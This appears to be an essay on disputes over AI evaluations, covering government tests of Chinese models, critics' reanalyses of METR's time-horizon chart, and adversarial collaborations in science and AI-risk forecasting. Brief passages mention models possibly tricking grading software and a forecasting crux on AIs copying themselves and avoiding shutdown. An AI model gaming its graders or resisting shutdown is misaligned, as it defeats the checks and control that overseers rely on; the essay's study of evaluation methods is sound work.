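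Analysts also disagree about the trend. CAISI's chart shows the US lead growing, while The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* notes that the Artificial Analysis index shows the lead holding roughly steady. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at around 3 percent, the smallest on record. A month later, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned of a lag of up to nine months. Both claims can be true, since DeepSeek V4 was only 3 points behind GPT-5.5 on one maths test in CAISI's table but eight months behind overall.

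### The 2026 tests of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

CAISI published its next evaluation of a Chinese model, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, in July 2026. It rates GLM-5.2's overall ability as similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older. In hacking, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

Since May, CAISI had added a hacking benchmark and dropped abstract reasoning, where DeepSeek V4 had done badly. If GLM-5.2 shares that weakness, the change made GLM-5.2 look better, so the change is hard to read as a trick against Chinese models. Because the tests differ, however, the six-month figure for GLM-5.2 and the eight-month figure for DeepSeek V4 do not measure quite the same thing.

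CAISI also made more visible efforts to get the best performance from the Chinese model, GLM-5.2. It used a prompt from the developer, Z.ai, on the maths tests, and found that scores were 5 to 10% lower without it. It also reproduced Z.ai's published results on two benchmarks. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding. On PortBench, CAISI measured 42% for GLM-5.2 and 61% for Opus 4.8. Critics don't have to rely on PortBench, which is secret, because Opus 4.8 also led on the public SWE-bench Verified, by 87% to 75%.

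The American models' scores are harder to check. CAISI tested GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview with the developers' outer safeguards switched off, so that refusals would not hide what the models could do. The public versions keep those safeguards on. A Chinese institute that reran the hacking tests could download the same GLM-5.2, but it could not use the American models with the safeguards off. If the public versions refused some tasks, the institute would measure a smaller gap without either side having made an error.

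Later that month, two allied governments jointly tested a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covered hacking. scaling01 had noted that none of the 35 benchmarks in Moonshot's published results tested it. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model fell well short of leading American models on hacking tasks but did better than GLM-5.2.

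The institutes also gave Kimi K3 access to a simulated company network and had it attempt a 32-step attack. It succeeded once in ten attempts, according to TechInformed. That proves the model can complete the attack, which may be all a safety official needs to know. But ten attempts give only a very rough estimate of how often it would succeed, since the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

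A joint test also produces only one result, so there are no separate scores to compare for errors. In 2024, the institutes found the fault in Singapore's testing by comparing three sets of scores. A Chinese critic who distrusts one of the two governments is also unlikely to be reassured by its ally. However, part of the work is open to anyone, because ExploitBench, one of the benchmarks the institutes used, is public and Moonshot has since released Kimi K3 for download.

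## One evaluation reanalysed by its critics: METR's time horizons

Outsiders can also check an evaluation without running any model if the evaluator releases its results. METR, the research group whose trial of AI-assisted programmers supplied one of Bertran and colleagues' datasets, has released the results behind its best-known chart. The chart plots each leading model's time horizon, which is roughly how long a human would need for the software tasks that the model completes half the time. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) describes optimists who take the chart as proof that human-level AI is close, safety campaigners who take it as a warning of catastrophe, and executives who have changed their companies' strategies because of it. Statisticians, bloggers and METR's own staff have since reanalysed the data, and their work amounts to an unplanned many-analyst study of an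 AI evaluation.

### From 228 tasks to one number

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the time humans typically take to complete tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon does not measure how long the model works, and models usually finish much faster than people.

The version of the test that METR used for the first half of 2026 has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks take humans from about one second to 30 hours. METR pays skilled contractors to attempt them and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports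 that METR had no usable human times for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate.

Each model then attempts each task six to eight times, using a scaffold that METR picks after trials on a separate, smaller set of tasks. Software marks each attempt pass or fail. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, human reviewers also check suspicious passes, in case the model tricked the marking software without doing the task.

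METR next fits a logistic curve to each model's results. The curve gives the model's probability of success, p, on a task that takes people time t:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here h is the 50% horizon, since p is one half when t equals h. The slope, β, sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, so the same curve gives:

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

If h is 12 hours, a slope of 0.6 gives an 80% horizon of about 1.2 hours, and a slope of 1.0 gives 3 hours. Two models with the same headline horizon can therefore differ a lot in how reliably they do short tasks.

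Many tasks are similar, so METR groups them into about 80 families and divides each task's weight by the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 tasks then counts as much as four unrelated tasks. To get a confidence interval, METR's software randomly resamples the families, tasks and attempts, refits the curve, and repeats this many times. The intervals are wide. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

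### Twelve hours, or five

In March 2026, METR published an audit of its own assumptions. It had just corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty in the fitting procedure that had made every curve slightly too shallow. The correction cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. METR then tried other choices that a reasonable analyst might have made. The effects were largest for Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon at the time:

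| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's corrected standard method | 11 h 59 min |
| Counting every task under 15 minutes as solved | 9 h |
| One slope for all models | about 8 h 20 min |
| Adjusting for errors in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusting for errors in task lengths | 5 h 20 min |

In the second row, giving the model credit for extra successes counterintuitively shortens its 50% horizon, because it makes the fitted curve steeper. A model with a 12-hour horizon should fail a one-minute task about once in 700 tries if the slope is 1.0, and about once in 50 if it is 0.6. Real models sometimes fail very easy tasks, so the fit settles on a shallow slope, and a shallow curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. When METR turned the easy failures into successes, the 50% horizon fell by a quarter and the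 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours.

METR tried eleven alternatives to its standard curve. For recent models, the reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. METR's usual method therefore gives a 50% horizon near the top of the defensible range and an 80% horizon near the bottom, which is hard to explain as an attempt to make AI look strong.

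Removing the roughly 15% of tasks that have public solutions changes most models' horizons by only 5 to 10%, but it cuts Opus 4.6's by 40%, almost entirely because of four AI research tasks. Opus 4.6 succeeded on at least 86% of its attempts at each of the four, while Opus 4.5 had not exceeded 50% on any. Contamination could produce that pattern. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. METR suspects that the drop is so large because a few tasks carry a lot of weight. Readers who don't trust Anthropic's word can use the seven-hour figure, which excludes the tasks with public solutions.

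METR was least sure about errors in the human times. It estimates that 80% of single human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest recorded times are probably shorter on average than recorded, because some rank that high only through error. METR simulated adding more error, measured the effect on the horizon, and extrapolated back to no error. This shortened Opus 4.6's horizon by 36%, but METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

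All of these choices mattered less than which tasks happened to be in the suite. METR puts that sampling error at about a factor of two in each direction, whereas the non-standard error, measured between the different curves for Opus 4.6, was a factor of about 1.5. A critic had pointed out the reason, which is that only 14 tasks in the first version of the suite took people between one and four hours, the range in which the leading models' horizons lay during 2025.

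Some critics complained that this imprecision could hide how strong a model is. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that Opus 4.6 might have been far above the trend, and that METR's chart cut off the top of the model's interval. It also objects that GPT-4's interval overlaps with that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a plainly better model. This objection is weaker because, as METR has noted, both models did the same tasks and so share some of the error.

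METR concluded that reasonable modelling choices mostly produce estimates within its published intervals. This was less true for older models. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve, and tested it on task families left out of the fit. The curve predicted results on those families better than METR's approach did. For some models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, it gave estimates outside METR's 95% intervals.

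### What "80% success" means

The 80% horizon held up worst, partly because analysts disagreed about its definition. One analyst refitted METR's data with a Bayesian model, which combines the data with assumptions stated in advance and lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. The analyst distinguished two meanings of "80% success on one-hour tasks". The typical version is the success rate on a one-hour task of average difficulty, while the marginal version is the success rate on a one-hour task picked at random. Suppose a model succeeds 98%, 80% and 20% of the time on three equally common kinds of one-hour task. Its success rate would be 80% on the typical task but 66% on a random one.

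For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the refit gave an 80% horizon of about 21 minutes in the typical sense and less than one minute in the marginal sense, compared with the 15 minutes or so that METR had reported. The analyst at first believed METR was calculating the typical version. A METR researcher replied that its calculation was closer to the marginal version, because METR fits its curve to attempts at all tasks of each length, including the unusually hard ones. The analyst accepted the correction.

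That settled the definition, but the estimates still differed. A statistician working with METR had built a separate Bayesian model, also using the marginal definition, and got 80% horizons for recent leading models about twice as long as METR's, while those from the outside refit were several times shorter. The statistician guessed that the outside model had treated errors in the experts' time estimates as real differences in difficulty. If so, the two analysts disagreed mainly about how to treat tasks for which there was no timed completion by a contractor.

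METR has called the 80% horizon something of an afterthought. METR's curve has only two parameters, so it cannot fit easy and hard tasks separately, and a model that improves on hard tasks can end up with a shorter 80% horizon.

### How long the tasks take people

The harshest published critique, Nathan Witkin's essay *Against the METR graph* in the AI newsletter Transformer, argues that the human times are far too long. METR recruited most of its contractors through its staff's professional network and collected an average of about three successful attempts per task. It paid them by the hour, which rewards slow work, and Witkin thinks the bonuses for speed were too uncertain to make up for this. Witkin also cites METR's own finding that, on problems from its internal code, the engineers who maintained that code were 5 to 18 times faster than contractors.

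METR agrees that its times probably overstate how long an expert needs. It recommends reading a "two-hour task" as one that a new hire or freelancer unfamiliar with the project could do in two hours. On that reading, the engineers' speed does not show an error in the data, but it does weaken predictions based on the chart about when AI will replace experienced staff.

Other critics think the human completion times are too short. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* is by someone who wrote a task for HCAST, METR's main task collection. Contractors could give up on a task, and METR mostly stopped them after eight hours, but it averaged only the times of successful attempts. If three people fail after eight hours and a fourth finishes in five, METR records five hours. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (November 2026) took failed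 attempts into account and got horizons 28 to 47% longer.

The contributor trusted the estimated times even less. METR's data listed the easy version of the contributor's task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10. METR had based its estimate on hours reported by a tester whom the contributor had recruited, and both earned more if the number was higher. Yet when the contributor removed every task with an estimated time, the overall trend hardly changed.

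Witkin's sharpest statistical point is that METR's confidence intervals treat the human times as exact. Witkin expected proper intervals for those times to be enormous. When ErnestScribbler included this uncertainty in the horizon estimates, the horizons' intervals widened by only 14%, because random errors on many tasks largely cancel. But if the contractors as a group were unusually slow or fast, by as much as individuals typically differ, the errors would not cancel and every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. Witkin was therefore right that METR had left out something important, but it is a possible bias, which no confidence interval based on the same contractors would reveal.

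METR did not comment on Witkin's essay before Transformer published it. Some readers replied that the chart still contains useful information about the speed of progress. Witkin answered in Transformer that the noise was too great to justify changing one's views in any direction, beyond accepting that AI is improving at software engineering.

### The growth rate

The reanalyses do not support Witkin on that point. In ErnestScribbler's checks, every variation changed the horizons' doubling time by less than 10%. Nguyen and Fithian's better-fitting curves did not contradict the exponential growth. Another critic reproduced the trend from each model's overall success rate, without looking at which tasks it had solved.

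If every task really takes people a fifth as long as METR thinks, every horizon shrinks to a fifth and the doubling time stays the same. Only an error that varies with task length can change the doubling time. Witkin argues that the error does vary this way, because specialists would save a lot of time on long tasks and almost none on very short ones. METR replies that its tasks span a factor of about 10,000 in length, or 13.3 doublings. If METR's times for the longest tasks are five times too long and its times for the shortest are correct, the true span is 11 doublings, and METR's original estimate of the doubling time rises from 7 months to 8.5.

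Claims about recent acceleration are much more fragile. Going from a one-hour horizon to a 12-hour one takes 3.6 doublings. If the 12-hour tasks actually take six hours, the rise is only 2.6 doublings, and the doubling time for that period is about 40% longer. A METR researcher has raised this problem internally, because most of the longest tasks have no human times. Changes to the task suite also affect these claims. *METR Time Horizons* reports that METR's estimate of the pace of progress rose considerably when its 2026 update added longer tasks and removed flawed ones.

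One attempt to overturn the trend failed. The task contributor kept only the tasks that METR rated as fully private and at first projected that AI would reach month-long tasks in 2039, about a decade later than METR's data implied. METR's researchers replied that this filter had removed all the shortest tasks, and with them every model released before 2023. They calculated that using 32 tasks instead of 170 widened the margin of error by a factor of 2.3, and that covering two years instead of six widened it by another factor of 3, for a total of 6.9. When the contributor put METR's short private tasks back, the date moved to 2030. This result is also the best available answer to Witkin's estimate that about two-thirds of the HCAST tasks carry some risk of contamination, but with margins that wide it is not a strong one.

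Forecasts held up much less well. The Bayesian refit tried four growth curves: steady exponential growth, two forms of accelerating growth, and growth that levels off. All four fitted the data through December 2025 about equally well, but three eventually reach month-long tasks and the fourth almost never does. A METR researcher objected that results going back to GPT-2 in 2019 would probably rule out some of the curves. When the analyst added those results, all four still fitted about equally well. METR does not defend long extrapolations either. It notes that in one well-known forecasting model, a single assumption about future acceleration can move the arrival of an AI that automates coding from 2028 to 2050.

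A doubling of the time horizon also may not always represent the same gain in capability. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on the chart. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* goes further and argues that benchmark data can show that one model is better than another, but not how many times better. If that is right, the exponential trend reflects METR's choice of units as much as it reflects AI progress. Even so, the units have a concrete meaning, and growth from seconds to hours shows large progress on these tasks.

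### The November 2026 suite

By spring 2026 the test was nearly too easy to measure the leading models. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to the chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Extending the suite would mean timing people on longer tasks, which few critics could afford to repeat. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and easily cost over a million dollars, not including the cost of writing the tasks.

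On 20 November, METR published a replacement suite with much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The report's full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. These results make an early levelling-off less likely, but week-long tasks are still much shorter than the month-long tasks on which the four growth curves differed.

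The update also addresses an older complaint, that METR's tasks are too tidy. In the original paper, no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, which Witkin thought should have been the headline. The paper also found that models were improving at similar rates on messy and tidy tasks. The new report includes work that calls for judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has argued that AI is a normal technology, called the more creative evaluations a welcome change. But these evaluations may be harder for an opponent to repeat, because METR's own staff judged whether an evaluation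 was useful, and another panel might have different standards.

The day after the update, Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google had released about their own staff's use of AI. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam inferred the extrapolated horizons from models' scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index instead of using horizons that METR had measured. The comparison also relies on the 80% horizon, the least stable of METR's numbers. But a factor of 33 is far too large for any of the choices in METR's audit to explain, and METR had found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight. A horizon measured on one kind of work is evidently a poor predictor of the horizon on another.

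### What the released data allowed

METR put its analysis code and results online, including each task's human time and whether that time came from contractors or an estimate. This let outsiders reproduce the headline trend, drop the tasks they distrusted and fit curves that METR had not tried. It also meant that reanalysis took little effort. ErnestScribbler reports that AI wrote practically all the code for the November reanalysis. Because both sides had the same files, METR's researchers could find the fault in the contributor's 2039 projection and identify the tasks that caused it.

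All of these analysts used METR's runs, however, so their agreement about growth is not independent evidence that the tasks were fair or that the software marked them correctly. Because most of the tasks are private, a critic can see that a model failed one of them eight times but cannot read the task to check whether it was broken. Engineers did read SWE-Bench Pro's tasks to check for this.

The public results also give only one combined human time per task, without the individual times. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its best contractors, the recorded times for those tasks are too short compared with the rest, and the true doubling time would be shorter than the chart suggests. ErnestScribbler could not test this and has asked METR for the data. A list of individual times with an anonymous code for each contractor would probably be enough to test it, and METR could publish that list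 without revealing the tasks.

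## Adversarial collaborations: what opponents agreed on and who changed their mind

METR's critics raised their objections after METR had chosen its tasks, timed its contractors and run the models. By then, METR could easily redo the analysis, but not the tasks. In an adversarial collaboration, opponents argue about the design before anyone collects data. Each side states its predictions, and together they plan a study and agree to publish it whatever the results.

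### Two early disputes in psychology

The first explicit example of an adversarial collaboration seems to be a 1988 study of workplace goals, as McQueen and Müller note in *Theoretical adversarial collaboration* (2026). Gary Latham argued that helping to set a goal makes little difference to people's commitment to it or their performance. Miriam Erez argued that it matters, and both had experiments to support their view. According to *It was science at its best*, from SIOP, a US society of workplace psychologists, each systematically reviewed the other's studies. They then designed joint experiments with another psychologist, Edwin Locke, as mediator.

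The four experiments showed that the conflict came mainly from a difference in the instructions. Erez assigned people a goal in a few words, while Latham explained the reasons for it. Both sets of earlier results could therefore be right for the way each researcher assigned goals.

Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, called the method adversarial collaboration. They thought it was new until Locke told them about the 1988 study, which they acknowledged in an *Erratum* (2001). Their dispute concerned a famous error. People who read a description of Linda, a politically active woman, often judge her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This cannot be correct, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

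Ralph Hertwig claimed that the error goes away if people estimate how many women out of 100 fit each description. He also thought that some people took "bank tellers and feminists" to mean all the bank tellers plus all the feminists, so he proposed clearer wordings. Daniel Kahneman disagreed with some of his predictions, and Barbara Mellers acted as arbiter. Asking for numbers out of 100 did not remove the error by itself, but with Hertwig's wordings it disappeared once the experimenters removed some unrelated filler questions. In the paper, the two men interpreted this differently. A 2021 replication listed in FORRT's record of the study found the error for Linda, no support for Hertwig's explanation, and no error for another character, James.

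### The procedure

Later collaborations vary in detail, but most follow roughly these steps:

1. Each side writes down its position, and the two sides check that they really disagree. Some scientific disputes are only about words, because the opponents use one term for different things.
2. Each side predicts the result of a possible experiment and says which results would change its mind. If the predictions are the same, the experiment can't settle the dispute.
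3. The two sides design the study together and fix the methods and analysis before they collect data.
4. A neutral arbiter, whom both sides trust, settles disputes about the design and keeps the work moving.
5. Everyone agrees beforehand to publish the results, whichever side they favour. Opponents who still disagree at the end write separate interpretations.

Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman proposed two further rules for opponents who are more hostile. The arbiter would control the data, and could publish with only one side if the other stopped cooperating.

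### Believers and sceptics in parapsychology

Researchers who believe in psychic abilities and researchers who doubt them have little trust in each other's laboratories. Marilyn Schlitz, a believer, and Richard Wiseman, a sceptic, had both tested whether people can sense an unseen person staring at them. Schlitz had found an effect and Wiseman had not. For *Experimenter effects and the remote detection of staring*, each ran a separate experiment in the same place, with the same equipment and volunteers from the same pool. Schlitz again found an effect, and Wiseman again did not.

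Schlitz, Wiseman and colleagues reported in *Of two minds* (2006) that a second joint study had produced the same split but a third had not. They left open whether the effect was real and something about the third study had disrupted it, or the earlier results came from chance or an unnoticed flaw. Both investigators could therefore keep their original beliefs.

Their shared design did not fully specify how each investigator behaved towards the volunteers. The psychologist Caroline Watt interviewed both of them about this because there was very little evidence about differences in how investigators behaved (Watt, 2005). AI evaluations have an advantage here because both sides can run the same code. But if the protocol lets each tester improve the prompts, the testers' skill can affect the result, just as an experimenter's manner can.

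The Transparent Psi Project tried to leave less room for competing explanations. In 2011, the psychologist Daryl Bem reported an experiment in which volunteers guessed which of two curtains on a screen hid a picture. The computer chose the curtain only after they had guessed. When the picture was erotic, volunteers guessed correctly in 53.07% of 1,560 trials, which Bem took as evidence that people can sense the future.

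Kekecs, Palfi and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the value of research studies in psychological science*, repeated Bem's experiment under a protocol that a panel of 29 researchers helped design. Fifteen panelists accepted the psychic interpretation of Bem's results and 14 rejected it. Bem took part. The process lasted about nine months, and the panel approved a written conclusion for each possible outcome.

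Ten laboratories tested 2,115 people, who guessed correctly in 49.89% of 37,836 trials. Bem's success rate would have produced about 1,200 more correct guesses. The plan required four statistical tests to give the same result before anyone could declare a finding, and all four favored chance. The study had a more than 95% chance of detecting a true success rate of 51%, but it would probably have missed one of 50.2%.

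Kekecs and colleagues also set up the data collection so that nobody could secretly change the results. The software sent the data directly to a public website that keeps every earlier version of a file, and anyone could watch the results accumulate there. Auditors also checked the project.

Some of these safeguards failed. After publication, a further audit by James Kennedy found several departures from the plan, which Kekecs and colleagues acknowledged in a correction (2023). An outside website was supposed to track every change to the testing software, but a new developer misunderstood this and stored only the starting version there. The server's access log overwrote itself every few days. The software auditor was not independent, because he had published with the leader of one participating laboratory. The project could not afford any of the independent auditors who had quoted a price.

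According to the correction, these lapses probably did not affect the conclusions, but some could have cast doubt on a positive result. A believer might object that someone could alter software to hide an effect as easily as to create one. The auditor's later inspection of the software makes such tampering unlikely, but it is weaker protection than the continuous tracking the panel had approved. Opponents who agree on a safeguard therefore also need to check during the study that it is working.

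Agreement on a protocol also doesn't show that the experiment is worth doing. The statistician Andrew Gelman explains in *Why I'm not participating in the Transparent Psi Project* (2017) that he declined to join the panel because he thought preregistration could not fix small effects and poor measurements. The panel didn't represent everyone in the dispute either. The organisers contacted 142 researchers, and about one in five ended up on the panel, according to the supplement by Kekecs (2023).

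It is unclear whether any believer on the panel changed their mind. Kekecs and colleagues planned to survey the members later, but no results seem to be available. The conclusion the panel approved did not require believers to give up much, since it allowed that psychic abilities might exist but be too rare or weak for this experiment to detect. A year later, Roe, French and Taylor (2024) described a continuing scientific debate in *Will the debate about 'psi' ever be settled?*.

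### Two theories of consciousness

The largest adversarial collaboration, Cogitate, compared two theories of consciousness. According to global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, and the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, is central to this process. Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with a network's ability to influence itself, and its supporters locate that network mainly towards the back of the brain.

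Supporters of two theories of consciousness, global neuronal workspace theory and integrated information theory, worked with neutral researchers to choose predictions on which the theories differed and to set criteria for passing or failing. Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues published the plan in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions* (2023). Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues reported the results in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (2025). Neutral teams recorded the brain activity of 256 people looking at faces, objects and letters, and analysed the data without the theories' supporters. They refined their methods on a third of the sample and saved the rest for the final test.

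Workspace theorists predicted a burst of activity in the prefrontal cortex when a picture appeared and another when it disappeared. In the main analysis, none of 655 electrodes there recorded both bursts. The same analysis detected the pattern at ten electrodes elsewhere in the brain, so the failure is hard to blame on the method.

Supporters of integrated information theory had predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronised for as long as a person saw the picture, but the teams found only brief synchronisation. This failure is somewhat easier to excuse, because only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas that mattered for this test. Still, activity at the back of the brain did last about as long as the picture, as integrated information theory implied, and the prefrontal cortex carried information about the kind of picture, as workspace theory implied.

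The paper gives no overall verdict. The neutral researchers set out the challenges to each theory, and then each camp interprets the results. Supporters of integrated information theory concluded that the results supported its overall claim about the back of the brain, but accepted that the synchronisation prediction had failed. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026) reports that workspace theorists also published their own interpretation.

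Part of the difficulty was that the experiment tested claims about where and when the brain activity occurs, but could not test either theory's mathematical or computational core. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that supporters could revise those claims and keep the core. Similarly, an AI company whose model fails a test of fixing security bugs can say that the test used the wrong kind of bugs. To prevent this, the company would have to say beforehand which failures would count against its broader claim.

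The worst quarrel involved people outside the collaboration. PsyPost's *Consciousness remains a mystery after major theory showdown* calls 2023 a particularly low point in the debate. That year, after the team presented its first results, more than 100 researchers signed an open letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience, partly in objection to news coverage that described it as a leading theory. The camps inside Cogitate had agreed to treat both theories as serious candidates, but that agreement did not bind outsiders.

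The only public concession came from Christof Koch, a supporter of integrated information theory. He had bet the philosopher David Chalmers that scientists would find a clear signature of consciousness in the brain within 25 years, and he conceded in 2023. Nautilus' *Inside the big bet on consciousness* reports that Cogitate's results supported the concession. But Koch was admitting that the field had made less progress than he expected, not that his preferred theory was wrong. He and other supporters of the two theories have since planned further tests on monkeys and mice, which Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026) describe in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*.

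### How often participants change their minds

In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) surveyed participants in adversarial collaborations about the experience. They contacted 87 scholars from 18 projects, and 29 scholars from 13 of those projects responded. About 34% said that they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, 24% said that nobody had, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. Many in the last group said they had learned when each side's theory holds.

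None of the 29 said that the results favoured their opponents more than themselves. Five complained that their opponents had not changed their minds enough. Isch and colleagues know of no adversarial collaboration in which one side openly admitted complete defeat. One arbiter suggested that both sides are usually partly right and that the opponents had probably exaggerated beforehand. People may also judge the evidence in their own favour, even after agreeing on how to collect it.

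Most participants found the work harder than an ordinary project, largely because the two sides had to discuss every choice of method at length. Most reported no personal conflict, or only minor conflict. Arbiters may have helped with this. Some moved opponents into separate email threads when negotiations became tense, and one analysed the data without knowing which experimental condition was which. Most participants rated the finished work above their other research, and nobody rated it lower. Of the 29 participants, 27 said they would do it again, although nine of those had reservations.

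These answers probably make the method look better than it is. Everyone who replied had finished or nearly finished a project, although Isch and colleagues had also found a project whose authors gave up on a joint paper. The survey also relied on people's memories of their earlier beliefs instead of measuring their beliefs before and after the project.

*AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) offers clearer evidence that opponents can converge. The study brought together two camps that disagreed about whether people overestimate the number of minority faces in a display even more when the faces belong to a group that is also a minority where the viewers live. Language models extracted the competing claims, identified the main disagreements and drafted experiments. The researchers refined the drafts into two preregistered experiments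 that varied the ethnicity of the faces and the ethnic make-up of the participants' communities.

People overestimated the number of minority faces, and did so more when the group was also a minority in their own community. After seeing the results, the two camps moved closer in their confidence in the main hypotheses. The question was narrow and the experiments addressed it directly, which probably helped. The AI's contribution is harder to judge because there was no comparison with a collaboration that didn't use it.

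### Whether readers trust the result more

People outside a dispute might trust a joint result more than one side's own study. Ceci and colleagues, quoted by the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo in *Severity and adversarial collaborations*, argue that joint tests "should inspire greater confidence" because each side badly wants to find flaws in the other's predictions. This is a good reason for readers to trust such a study, but it doesn't show that they do. A direct test would give readers the same result and vary only whether they think one side or both sides produced it.

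These cases offer only indirect evidence, and it is not very encouraging. The psi debate continued after believers and sceptics approved the same protocol, and the open letter followed Cogitate's first results. In Isch and colleagues' survey, one participant predicted that people who preferred simple experiments supporting their existing views would ignore the joint work. Others, though, said their joint papers had more impact or won them more appreciation.

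### Forecasting a catastrophe from AI

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute organised an adversarial collaboration on how likely AI is to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Eleven participants were concerned about this risk and eleven were sceptical. The concerned participants were experts on AI or its risks, while most of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events.

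The median concerned participant initially put the risk at 25%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.10%. After eight weeks of reading, forecasting and debating, the medians were 20% and 0.12%. Sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on this work, and the concerned group spent 31. The concerned group's small shift may not have been due to the debate. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because officials and the public had started paying more attention to the danger after GPT-4 came out.

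Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning. The concerned group started from the fact that more intelligent species, such as humans, have often driven others extinct.

Participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change their forecasts, and mostly chose ones that would be settled by 2030. A crux can be expected to narrow a disagreement only if the two sides differ on how likely each answer is. Otherwise, any narrowing under one answer is offset, on average, by widening under another.

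For example, suppose a concerned forecaster puts the risk at 20% and a sceptic puts it at 1%, and a test will show whether AI has some dangerous ability. The numbers below are invented:

| | Concerned forecaster | Sceptic | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI passes the test | 80% | 10% | |
| Risk forecast now | 20% | 1% | 19 points |
| Risk forecast if AI passes | 24% | 5.5% | 18.5 points |
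| Risk forecast if AI fails | 4% | 0.5% | 3.5 points |

Each person's current forecast is the average of the forecasts they would make after each of the two results, weighted by how likely they think each result is. Here the gap shrinks under either result, but barely if AI passes.

The best crux for narrowing the real gap was also a capability test, namely whether METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar group would find before 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, close about 5% of the gap, or roughly one of the 20 percentage points. The groups disagreed much more about what would happen after 2030 than about what they could observe before then.

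The result might also depend on who took part, since other experts might have been easier or harder to persuade. Open Philanthropy, a funder of work on AI risk, paid for the project, and its staff helped to find the concerned participants. The two groups were much closer on the broader question of how likely AI is to cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. The median sceptic said 30% and the median concerned participant said 40%.

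### Disputes about what a model can do

No adversarial collaboration on an AI model's capabilities seems to have been published. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but each ran its own tests, and they did not design a joint study to settle a disagreement. Such a study would be useful because, as Open Philanthropy notes, disputes about AI risk often rest on disagreements about how fast AI will progress. But the forecasting project suggests that settling a question about capabilities may leave most of a dispute about risk unresolved.

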